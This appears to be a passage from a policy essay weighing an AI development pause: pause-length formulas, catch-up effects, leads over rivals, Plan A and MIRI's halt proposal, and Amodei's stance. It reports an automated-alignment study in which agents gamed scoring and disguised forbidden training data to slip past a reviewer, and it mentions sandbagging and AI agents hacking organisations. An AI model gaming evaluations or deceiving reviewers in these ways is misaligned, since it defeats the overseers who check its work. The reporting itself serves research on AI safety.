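Let A be the number of years of safety work that remain at the normal pace, and let q be the speed of that work during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. The pause then has to last

A/q years.

With A = 1 and q = 0.5, that is two years. Safety work may slow down during a pause because some of it needs models that the pause prevents anyone from building. But if a company moves people and chips into safety, q may exceed 1.

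Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute proposed one. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the formula, q was close to zero. He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he would use the time for more careful operations, alignment, testing and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Thomas would also build up independent auditing, investigate individual incidents in depth and prepare for biological attacks. Most of this work can be done with existing models.

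Extra computing power speeds up safety work, but with diminishing returns. In Gan's model, raising safety's share of a company's computing power from 5% to 100% makes the work less than three times as fast. If the same relationship holds in between, going from 5% to 25% gives a q of about 1.7. These figures come from the model's assumptions, not measurements. Staff may be harder to reassign than chips, because an engineer who has spent years making training more efficient needs time to become a good alignment researcher.

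The slowest part of the work has the most effect on q. Suppose half the remaining work runs at 1.7 times its normal speed. The other half would benefit from a stronger model and runs at only 0.3 times its normal speed without one. If the same team does one half after the other, a year of work takes

0.5/1.7 + 0.5/0.3 = 1.96 years,

so q is about 0.5. Doubling the speed of the faster half would save less than two months. If some of the work can't be done at all without a stronger model, no pause is long enough to finish it, and the developer has to build that model under tight restrictions or accept a weaker standard.

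### Whether AI can do the safety work

Existing AI models would still be available during a pause and could do part of the research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well models do this work. They built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and asked them to reduce ten known alignment failures, including deception, obeying jailbreaks and sycophancy (giving in to a user's false beliefs).

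For each failure, five agents worked in parallel on a small open-weight model for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five benchmarks, and the agents shared their results and tried again. The rules banned copying behaviour from a stronger model, training on test data and any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities.

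For all ten failures, the agents' leading method beat the untrained model on an additional benchmark that the agents had never seen. The gains also held on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers earned $150 an hour.

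This comparison favours the agents, because they could try about 150 methods and keep the best one, while the researchers couldn't revise an idea after seeing how it performed, so Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest. They also note that researchers at frontier companies might have done better.

Their second experiment is closer to what safety work during a pause would involve. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model than itself. In about 60 hours it tested over 50 sets of training data, and the best raised the early version's alignment score to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same kind of automated audit that produced the score. The seven-point difference may well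 understate how far Sonnet 5's result fell short of Anthropic's.

A monitor found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score, while in some they disguised forbidden training data to get it past a reviewer. None of the reported methods came from cheating. However, these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and Chen and colleagues warn that a more determined agent could tamper with the scoring.

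The study makes it plausible that AI could greatly speed up work on failures that researchers can already measure easily. The discoveries most likely to delay a safety case, such as how to show that a model isn't sandbagging, have no comparable benchmark. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, so each experiment would take a long time. Chen and colleagues therefore expect that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also cite Bowkis and colleagues' argument that an automated researcher can be dangerous on tasks people find hard to check, because its mistakes may go unnoticed.

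If AI makes 60% of a year's safety work ten times as fast and can't help with the rest, the work takes about five and a half months. Doing that 60% instantly would save only about three more weeks. A company can use AI for safety work without pausing, but many of the agents and chips that could do that work will instead be making its models more capable.

### Unused chips and algorithms

A two-year pause doesn't necessarily make later capabilities two years late. If developers recover a share c of the lost progress afterwards, the pause postpones capability by

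(1 − c) × A/q years.

If developers make up 40% of the lost time after a pause (c = 0.4), a two-year pause gains 1.2 years. They can catch up because unused chips may accumulate during the pause, as may better methods (a software overhang).

This was a major point of dispute after the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter. Opponents of a pause warned that progress would jump as soon as the pause ended, leaving society less time to adapt to each advance. Supporters answered that a pause would also reduce demand for chips and slow the research that depends on large experiments. Both effects are plausible, so c depends on which is larger.

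Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If computing power for training also triples every year, as in the earlier example, chips and algorithms contribute about equally to growth in effective compute. The table gives rough estimates of how much of the growth lost during a pause would be available to developers when the pause ended. Speeds are relative to the usual number of doublings a year.

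| Growth of computing power during the pause | Algorithmic progress during the pause | Share recovered (c) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | Normal speed | 100% |
| Normal speed | Half speed | 76% |
| Half speed | Half speed | 50% |
| Half speed | 30% of normal speed | 40% |
| None | Half speed | 24% |

The true shares would probably be lower, because developers also learn from training and using each generation of models, and stored chips can't replace that experience.

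Short pauses probably have a high c. Companies order chips long in advance, and Anthropic's commitments to rent chips and servers would stay in place through a pause of a few months. Lifland puts the effect of Anthropic's six-week delay at two to three days, which implies a c of about 0.94. Stopping research too would lower c considerably. But the AI Futures Project expects people to keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models even if companies are allowed to use their chips only to serve customers. It is more worried about long international halts, in which unused chips could become "dry tinder" for very fast progress if the agreement collapsed.

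Catching up brings the benefits of AI sooner, but it leaves less time to prepare for the next level. In the example, developers recover 0.8 years of progress, which is 12 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the recent rate. The whole gain might come with the first new model.

### Whether a lesser measure would be enough

Limited release protects against misuse by customers. For today's models, thezvi concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems in practice, apart from the economic and social effects. But limited release, like a release hold, does nothing to prevent theft or misbehaviour during training. Better containment and stronger security address those dangers more directly, and a company that has both in time needs a pause much less.

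Developers could also build "tool AI" instead of systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, as Anthony Aguirre proposed in 2025. Narrower systems might provide many of the same benefits without the risk that an agent will seek power, though Carlsmith suspects they would provide fewer of those benefits than Aguirre hopes. Companies would also have to stop training the more dangerous kind, so for frontier models this alternative amounts to a pause.

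Samuel Hammond, whom thezvi also quotes, gives a reason to expect that measures short of a pause will become inadequate. Until now, researchers have been able to study each model while people built the next one. Once AI has automated model development, Hammond expects a jump like that from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.6 at least every 24 hours, instead of every three to six months. That rate is speculative, but even monthly jumps would be too fast for a four-month outside assessment like the one Apollo is making at OpenAI. Limiting release wouldn't help, because the jumps would happen inside the company. Hammond wants "buffers" between jumps, and if these were mandatory, they would amount to a series of short pauses.

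The fourth premise is therefore fairly weak for a model whose main danger is that it could help a novice make a weapon, because access limits and classifiers are designed to prevent that. It is much stronger for a model that can do most AI research by itself.

### How much time is needed

Amodei thinks "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland wants the risk to be very small, which he expects to take many years. Even if AI speeds up the research, he doesn't believe developers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI.

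Part of this disagreement is about the standard, since a risk can be greatly reduced and still be far from very small. But Amodei also wrote in November that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for an international slowdown, would pause development for "a couple of years", according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. That is consistent with Lifland's many years if development remains slow after the pause.

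If readiness depends on a discovery, A is unknown and the formula can't give a date. In the earlier example, a research problem has an 80% chance of being solvable and, if it is, a 30% chance of being solved in each year. The chance of a solution is 24% after one extra year of research, 41% after two, 67% after five and 78% after ten, with each further year adding less than the one before. With a q of 0.5, the pause would have to be twice as long for the same chances. Amodei's year or two would be valuable in this example, but would probably leave the problem unsolved.

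Carlsmith suggests judging whether another year of delay is worthwhile by comparing the risk it removes with the risks people run while they wait. About 0.75% of the world's population dies each year, and in the most optimistic case safe superintelligence would prevent all those deaths. He also assumes a 0.1% annual chance of an existential catastrophe from some other cause. To be worthwhile, another year must then lower the risk of an AI catastrophe by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight one gives to people now alive. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that for several years, though maybe not for decades.

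The two-year pause in the example postpones the benefits by 1.2 years. If only people now alive count, it has to lower the risk by 0.9 percentage points to be worthwhile. Starting from a risk of 5%, the extra safety work would have to remove nearly a fifth of the danger. Bostrom's model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, which Carlsmith considers too high, and at that rate the work would have to remove three-fifths. From a starting risk of 75%, either requirement is easy to meet. From 1%, the work would have to remove almost all of the danger at Carlsmith's death rate, and at Bostrom's even removing all of it would not justify the pause. Carlsmith therefore criticises advocates who favour a pause at any level of risk, or who would end one only after something like a formal proof of safety.

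Carlsmith also rejects the idea that people worried about AI should work only on restraint. He discusses Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's proposal to use the time to enhance human intelligence and leave alignment to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith expects most versions of this plan to take more than a decade, and doubts that a pause would last that long. He would rather spend the time on alignment research with real AI systems, much of it automated, which he thinks is worth doing even without a pause. According to thezvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the blogger Scott Alexander holds a similar position. He supports a global pause but thinks it probably won't happen, so he wants companies that take alignment seriously to prepare for development without one.

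### Pausing now or just before the most dangerous capability

Catching up also affects when a pause does the most good. If developers pause for L years just before they reach a dangerous capability, they complete qL years of safety work first. If they pause much earlier, they still do that work, but then make up some of the lost progress before reaching the dangerous capability, which costs them cL years of normal safety work. An early pause therefore adds only

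(q − c) × L years.

With q = 0.5 and c = 0.4, a two-year pause adds a year of safety work if it comes late, but only about ten weeks if it comes early. If c is greater than q, an early pause leaves developers less prepared than no pause.

If c is 0.94 and safety work continues at normal speed, Anthropic's six-week delay adds only two or three days of preparation for dangerous models in later years. To add more, Anthropic has to speed up safety work, for example with the staff it has moved. But all six weeks count for the training run the delay is supposed to make secure, because the delay comes just before it.

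Late pauses should also have a higher q, because researchers would have better models to study and to help them. But it is hard to know when to stop. In Gan's scenario, developers cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. A government that planned to stop them halfway, but took three months to confirm they had reached that point, would stop them at the top. The AI Futures Project adds that a government may change its mind before the planned pause, and that starting early sets a precedent and gives regulators practice. Before the pause, a company that can't keep out state spies may also be building stronger models for them to steal. Carlsmith points out that more capable AI may make biological attacks easier, so a later pause could mean waiting in a more dangerous world.

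Some people already want a pause. In August Senator Bernie Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to honour their companies' earlier promises to stop, citing the Hugging Face attack and the first use of AI to create new viruses. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, argued that the danger justified even a single company stopping on its own, which would make it easier for others to follow. thezvi disagreed, but far less confidently than two weeks earlier. By 1 December the AI Futures Project, whose members had been divided in August, favoured pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, according to Lifland.

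Fist and Khan favor preparing now and leaving the decision for later, starting with policies that would have little downside if the risks turn out to be overblown. Carlsmith likewise wants governments to start "building the brakes". He expects a check at each new level of capability to work better than a single long pause, as long as developers can realistically meet the standard for continuing.

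Preparing before pausing makes sense only if there is time to prepare. If the November forecasts are right and a Superhuman AI Researcher becomes feasible during 2027, waiting to pause until just before it does would delay the pause by at most a year. A government that spends that year drafting rules may miss both chances to pause. But there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that even an Automated Coder won't be feasible until after 2029, in which case a two-year pause starting now would probably end before researchers had the models they most needed to study.

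## The case against pausing: rivals, lost benefits and enforcement

Opponents of a pause have three main objections. A developer that pauses for two years gives its rivals two years to catch up. During that time, people go without whatever benefits better models would have brought them. If the pause is compulsory, officials also have to decide who may train which models.

### How much of a lead there is to spend

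According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier developers are seldom more than a few months apart, and seldom more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. If the company were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, a six-week delay would use up half its lead.

These figures are a chief executive's judgments, given as rough upper limits, not averages. Epoch AI's estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by about four months is measured from the benchmark results of published models, so it indicates how soon anyone can download something comparable to the best public model, but not who could train the next one. It also understates the lead of a company that holds its best models back. Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models about four months before the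 public got one, so an open-weight model that matched the public version four months later would be about eight months behind Anthropic.

None of these leads is longer than a one-year readiness gap. The table shows where a developer would stand if it paused alone for a year and made no progress while its rivals kept their usual pace.

| Lead | What the figure measures | Position after a year |
|---|---|---|
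| A few months between American developers | Amodei's judgment of the usual maximum | About nine months behind, if the lead was three months |
| 6–12 months over Chinese models | Amodei's judgment of the usual maximum | Level, or up to six months behind |
| About four months over open-weight models | Benchmark results of published models | About eight months behind models anyone can download |

A careful company that pauses may leave the frontier to a careless one, which could build the dangerous model anyway. Rivals may not wait. Google released four Gemini 4 models in the roughly five weeks before 18 November, Freedom Bunker reports. Anthropic also expects to lose influence if it falls behind. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices help a company attract good staff, so competitors copy those practices to keep up. He thinks this works best for the leading company,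 though he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

thezvi replies that a company racing for first place encourages others to race too, and that it can set an example from second place. Amodei concedes that the effect still works from there, only less powerfully. But this is an answer about influence. It doesn't help if the new leader builds something dangerous.

Bostrom finds a pause fairly attractive when only the leader pauses and uses its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause needs no regulator, and it ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the case for caution is very clear, the competitor may agree to pause too. But he says it is unclear who is ahead, and that any lead is only a few months. The objection is therefore right about a single company facing a one-year gap, because the company could pause for a few months but would then need its rivals to pause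 too.

### Rules that bind the rivals

A domestic rule would stop all American developers at once, so none would lose ground to another. They could still lose their lead over China, but China might take longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind. Daniel Kokotajlo argues that Chinese progress largely builds on American progress, so slowing the United States slows China too. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who present his views for the 80,000 Hours podcast, report that he now wants the United States to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it.

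Suppose American developers are nine months ahead of Chinese developers and both normally gain 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which makes the lead about 11 points. If an American pause left Chinese developers with nothing new to copy and slowed them by a third, they would need 13.5 months to catch up instead of nine. American developers could then pause for a year and stay slightly ahead, but they would fall behind during an 18-month pause. The security gap estimated earlier for a model that needs SL5 was 18 months to four years.

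The United States could also try to lengthen its lead over China. The Indian Express reports that Amodei backs restrictions on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation (training a model on the outputs of someone else's model). thezvi thinks the American lead is more secure than Amodei suggests, partly because he doubts that China would push the frontier much further after catching up. Lifland wants an agreement between the two countries, because no plausible lead over China would cover the many years of slowdown he thinks are needed.

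The AI Futures Project published its version of that agreement in 2026 as *AI 2040: Plan A*. Axios' *First look* describes it as a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence to 2040. China and the United States would begin, and every country that controls a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain would eventually join. Each government would regulate its own companies, and the others would check. Kokotajlo gives the plan four principles:

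- Buy time by replacing a sudden acceleration of AI research with steady yearly progress.
- Make companies publish nearly everything about how they train models, though not the weights themselves.
- Spread AI widely, so that other companies and countries catch up with the frontier.
- Keep the slowdown reversible, so that if the deal collapses, governments destroy the data centres built under it and nobody can race ahead with the extra chips.

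Development would continue under the plan until the mid-2030s, when AI could outperform top human experts. The parties would then pause, indefinitely if nobody had solved alignment.

Verification depends on how concentrated computing power is. According to Rodriguez and Cox, about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI sits in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. Checking them would require single-digit billions of dollars of initial hardware and might add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. According to the plan, a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with projects run openly.

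That argument holds while the open projects are still advancing, but it weakens once they stop. Suppose a leading developer has a fifth of the world's AI chips when the deal begins, and one covert project gets the entire undeclared 1%, giving it a twentieth of the leader's computing power. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given result every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, the covert project can match the results the leader had when the deal began in just under three years. The transparency that exposes dangerous research would also help covert projects, because everyone else would be publishing their methods. A decade-long halt therefore has to restrict research as well as chips, and research is harder for governments to monitor than data centres.

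The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wants a stricter agreement. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its Technical Governance Team proposed first building an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to restrict dangerous AI work everywhere. Governments would later use it to halt frontier development until researchers were justifiably confident that development could resume without catastrophe, which might take decades. The team rates the risks of losing control of AI, misuse and war as low under this approach, and the risk of locking in a bad outcome, such as a stable global dictatorship, as medium. It has since drafted an international agreement, which Lifland mentions alongside Plan A as a possible deal to negotiate.

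The team admits that a halt would be hard to implement and is not a complete strategy. Its agenda lists about 400 research questions, including how to monitor the computing power that governments know about and what other tools are available. Compliance is probably harder under a halt than under Plan A, because a country that cheats while all the others have stopped needs only modest progress to take the lead.

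Bostrom warns that an agreement could create a prisoner's dilemma in which some parties cheat, or a conflict in which they accuse one another of cheating. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much enthusiasm so far. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Chip restrictions that lengthen the American lead look like evidence for this charge, which makes an agreement harder to reach. The two governments have at least set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

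Kokotajlo replies that the United States and China don't have to trust each other to coordinate. In the Second World War the United States and the Soviet Union coordinated constantly while Soviet spies were inside the American atomic bomb project. He also thinks AI gives a government more reason for restraint than nuclear weapons did, because its own AI could turn on it. But the wartime allies had an obvious common enemy, and China and the United States would first have to agree that a badly aligned AI is a comparable threat.

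The group behind the plan gives it, or something like it, a 5 to 20% chance of happening, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. The attempt could still be worthwhile. If the risk at full speed is 75%, as in the group's example, a deal would cut it by 60 percentage points, so a 5% chance of a deal lowers the expected risk by three points and a 20% chance lowers it by 12. The attempt does more harm than good only if failure raises the risk by more than about three points in the first case or 15 in the second. Failure could well do that if the United States gave up its lead before learning that China wouldn't join. Lifland's fallback is to resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China, and to try to slow China down as well.

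### What a delay costs

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure most diseases and reverse ageing, each year of delay would allow tens of millions of deaths that it could have prevented. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because people can stay safe by refusing to play.

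His simplest model compares launching now with never launching. People have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, if it keeps their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. They gain expected years of life whenever

(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40,

where p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. Any risk below about 97% is then acceptable. Most of this result comes from the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the acceptable risk would fall to a third.

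The more relevant model asks how long to wait. It maximizes the expected remaining years of life of people who are alive today. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ the rate afterwards (1/1,400), and r the continuous rate at which safety work reduces the risk. The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so that r is 0.105. The formula gives a threshold of 18.6%, which the risk reaches after eight months. After that, another year of safety work would save fewer expected years of life than that year's deaths would take away.

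The next table shows the results when one or more of these assumptions change. The last three rows are new calculations using Bostrom's formula, and the rest are his results.

| Change to the example | Best wait |
|---|---|
| None | 8 months |
| Initial risk of 5% | None |
| Initial risk of 50% | 9.4 years |
| Risk falls by 1% a year | None |
| Risk falls by 50% a year | 2.6 years |
| Later years count for less, at 3% a year | 2.6 years |
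| The same discounting, and life after launch is twice as good | None |
| 0.75% of people die each year before launch | About 11 years |
| Future generations count as much as the living | About 7 years |
| Future generations count ten times as much as the living | About 28 years |

Lowering the assumed death rate from Bostrom's 2.5% a year to the actual 0.75%, which Carlsmith uses, lengthens the delay from months to many years. Bostrom's figure follows from an average of 40 years left to live. The rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so the 11-year delay is somewhat too long, but the rate for the next few years is much closer to 0.75%.

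In the last two rows, losing all future generations counts as much as losing 1,400 years for every living person, or ten times as much, and waiting does those generations no harm. Bostrom deliberately left future generations out, and he says at the start of the paper that anyone who wants the best date all things considered would have to include other factors. In the online discussion of the paper, a commenter who appears to be Bostrom adds that he wouldn't argue that counting only existing people is the correct stance. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, nevertheless reads the paper as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. His reading fairly describes the first half of Bostrom's advice, which is to move quickly towards the capability, but leaves out the second half, which is to be ready for a brief pause before full deployment.

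Bostrom also argues that the old, the sick and the poor should usually prefer an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and well off. The old and the sick may not live to see the benefits, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore accept more risk. This argument is awkward for advocates of a pause, many of whom are probably young, healthy and well off themselves.

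The economist Charles Jones asks a similar question about income. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, maximizes expected utility, a measure of how much people value what they consume, and counts death as zero. In his example AI raises growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% annual chance of extinction. Society should keep using it as long as

δ × v ≤ g,

where δ is the annual chance of extinction, g is growth, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States v is about 6. With δ at 1% the left side is 6%, below the 10% growth, so society continues. At 2% it is 12%, and society should stop at once.

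As people get richer, v rises, because an extra dollar is worth less to them and their lives are worth more. How quickly it rises depends on how fast extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income is equally welcome (logarithmic utility), society should run the AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If income loses its value faster, with a standard coefficient of 2 instead of 1, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% risks to illustrate the trade-off, and few people would claim to know the true figure that precisely.

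By the same rule, postponing 10% growth by a year is worthwhile if it removes more than 10%/6, or about 1.7 percentage points, of extinction risk. That is a twelfth of the risk if it starts at 20%, and a third if it starts at 5%. Giving weight to future people reverses Bostrom's result but changes nothing in Jones's simple model. In Jones's model, future people never exist if the world ends, but otherwise they enjoy the higher consumption for ever, so counting them raises the loss from extinction and the gain from growth in the same proportion.

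Jones identifies an important exception to his cautious results. If AI also lowers death rates, society can accept much larger risks, because longer lives don't lose their value the way extra income does. In effect, this brings his model closer to Bostrom's. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) added the option to pause and growth from sources other than AI, both of which weaken the case for accepting high risks. Houlden later found an error in the code for the table of optimal pauses. In the corrected table, a pause is optimal in some cases where the original showed none.

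Spending money to reduce risk may sacrifice less than waiting would. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts from the figure of about $10 million at which American agencies value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of GDP per head. After allowing for the chance that the money achieves little, he finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of his scenarios, even if he gives no weight to future generations. That would be roughly $290 billion a year in the United States. Opponents of a pause who cite the value of AI's benefits should find this figure hard to reject, since it comes from the same kind of reasoning. But spending can't replace waiting if the work can't go any faster, as with secure chips or a missing discovery.

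Supporters of a slowdown also dispute how much people would lose. Kokotajlo expects that even if AI stayed at its present level, it would transform society over 20 years about as much as the internet did. In the Plan A scenario, the economy still grows by around 85% a year in the early 2030s. That figure is as speculative as Bostrom's 1,400 years. But hospitals and laboratories have barely begun to use existing models, so the benefits would keep growing during a pause in training. A pause would mostly delay cures and discoveries that only a stronger model could produce.

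### Who would run a pause, and whom it would favour

Even people who accept the danger may not trust anyone to enforce a pause. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote at length in his November essay about aligning AI but said nothing about how to restrain the officials who could shut it down. He called the proposal "Skynet with a press office", after the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films.

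Officials could make honest mistakes as well as abuse their power. Suppose one model in 20 is too dangerous to train further, and assessors catch 80% of the dangerous models but also block 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 100 models, they would stop four dangerous ones and nine or ten harmless ones, so about 70% of their decisions to block would be wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on the harm a missed model could do. If a mistaken block delays a company by three months and a missed model could start a pandemic, the agency is doing a good job. But companies will publicise every mistaken block, and nobody will see which disasters the agency prevented.

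Bostrom thinks that allowing development once it meets a safety standard might in theory be better than a moratorium, but that regulators would struggle to define the standard precisely enough. He also worries about rules that add paperwork and slow down useful products without addressing the real danger.

Others suspect that the leading companies want these rules to keep competitors out. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large firms can absorb the cost of compliance and influence common standards more easily than new competitors can. If outside assessments and a secure cluster cost $500 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, but 50% for a challenger with $1 billion. A capability threshold exempts small companies only until they approach the frontier and begin to threaten the leaders.

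The objection that leading companies could use regulation to protect their position applies more to expensive standards than to a pause. If nobody may train a model stronger than today's best, smaller companies catch up with the leaders, which Plan A treats as a goal. A leading company seeking protection would gain more from a costly licence than from a halt, so critics have more reason to be suspicious of Amodei's proposal for licensed testers than of a proposal for everyone to pause.

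The motives of both sides can be questioned, but they do not settle whether the danger is real. Alberto notes that some readers saw Amodei's September essay as a marketing ploy before Anthropic's stock-market listing. Jensen Huang, who dismisses warnings of human extinction as "doomsday narratives", runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that a pause would leave idle.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former Trump adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accepts that some caution is warranted, CBS News reports. But he says the warnings are "becoming a panic" and that AI companies should manage the risks themselves. The companies were already managing their own risks in 2026 when their agents broke into other organisations during tests. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* adds the example of Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max under pressure to catch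 up with Airbus. Biologists restrained themselves in 1975 by agreeing on precautions for new DNA techniques at Asilomar, but they were scientific rivals with far less money at stake.

The Blaze also cites GPT-2 as a false alarm. OpenAI withheld the model in 2019, when Amodei was its research director, and it now looks primitive. One needless delay is poor evidence about models that have since hacked real companies. But critics still use GPT-2 to argue against pausing seven years later, which supports another of Bostrom's warnings, that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need.

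A pause might also lead companies to hide their work or move it to countries with laxer rules. An exemption for national security would shift work to the military, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. MIRI's team describes a more extreme possibility, in which countries keep AI development slow by threatening to sabotage one another's projects. This needs little cooperation, but the team rates its risk of war as high. Bostrom says that strictly enforcing a global ban could require a control apparatus that leads towards totalitarian government.

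Finally, a temporary halt may never end. Each time the date for resuming arrives, the people in charge can find a reason to wait longer, especially if they are healthy and comfortable. Some politicians want a permanent ban on superintelligent AI. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill that would impose one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

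Lawmakers could reduce the risk of a pause lasting too long by making it expire unless they vote to renew it, but it could then end before the safeguards are ready. The choice between an expiring pause and an open-ended one depends on which mistake is easier to correct. A country that pauses for too long can resume development, provided it hasn't lost too much to a rival, but it can't take back a model that has escaped its control. This favours caution when the risk is high, but not when it is so low that a long pause would cause more deaths than it prevented.

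### Amodei's position

Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. Yet he wants the government to be able to block individual training runs, internal deployments and releases. In June he had already asked for mandatory testing and a power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

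These positions are compatible as long as some developers can meet the standard. A block stops one model until its developer improves the protections, whereas a general pause stops every developer, whatever the state of their safeguards. If one of five American developers fails to meet the standard, the other four preserve the country's lead and the public still gets new models.

Blocks and a pause have the same effect if no developer can meet the safety standard. Suppose the standard for the next level of capability requires a reliable way to detect a model that deliberately underperforms in tests, and no such method exists. A government that applied the standard honestly would have to block every developer until somebody found one. China would gain as much from those blocks as from a pause of the same length, and patients would wait as long for new medicines. Amodei's first two reasons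 therefore count equally against blocks and a pause. Only the third explains why he prefers blocks, because if developers can make AI safe quickly enough, blocks will be short and won't all come at once.

thezvi, who thinks Amodei asserts that belief without explaining it, wants him to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. If he would, his real objection is the rivals, and he ought to put much more effort into an agreement with China. Lifland notes that the November essay mentions international coordination only sparingly, although it was one of the three steps in Amodei's September plan. If he wouldn't, he needs to show that the benefits of continuing outweigh the risk even when no rival is forcing the pace.

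Whether the policy works also depends on the length of the gap. If safeguards arrive six months late, the US government could block every American developer and probably still keep its lead over China, but if they arrive two years late, it would have to give up either the lead or the standard. Amodei hasn't said which he would choose. His promise that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely doesn't cover this case, because a company can be confident that safe AI will be possible in 2031 and still have no safe way to train its next model in 2028.
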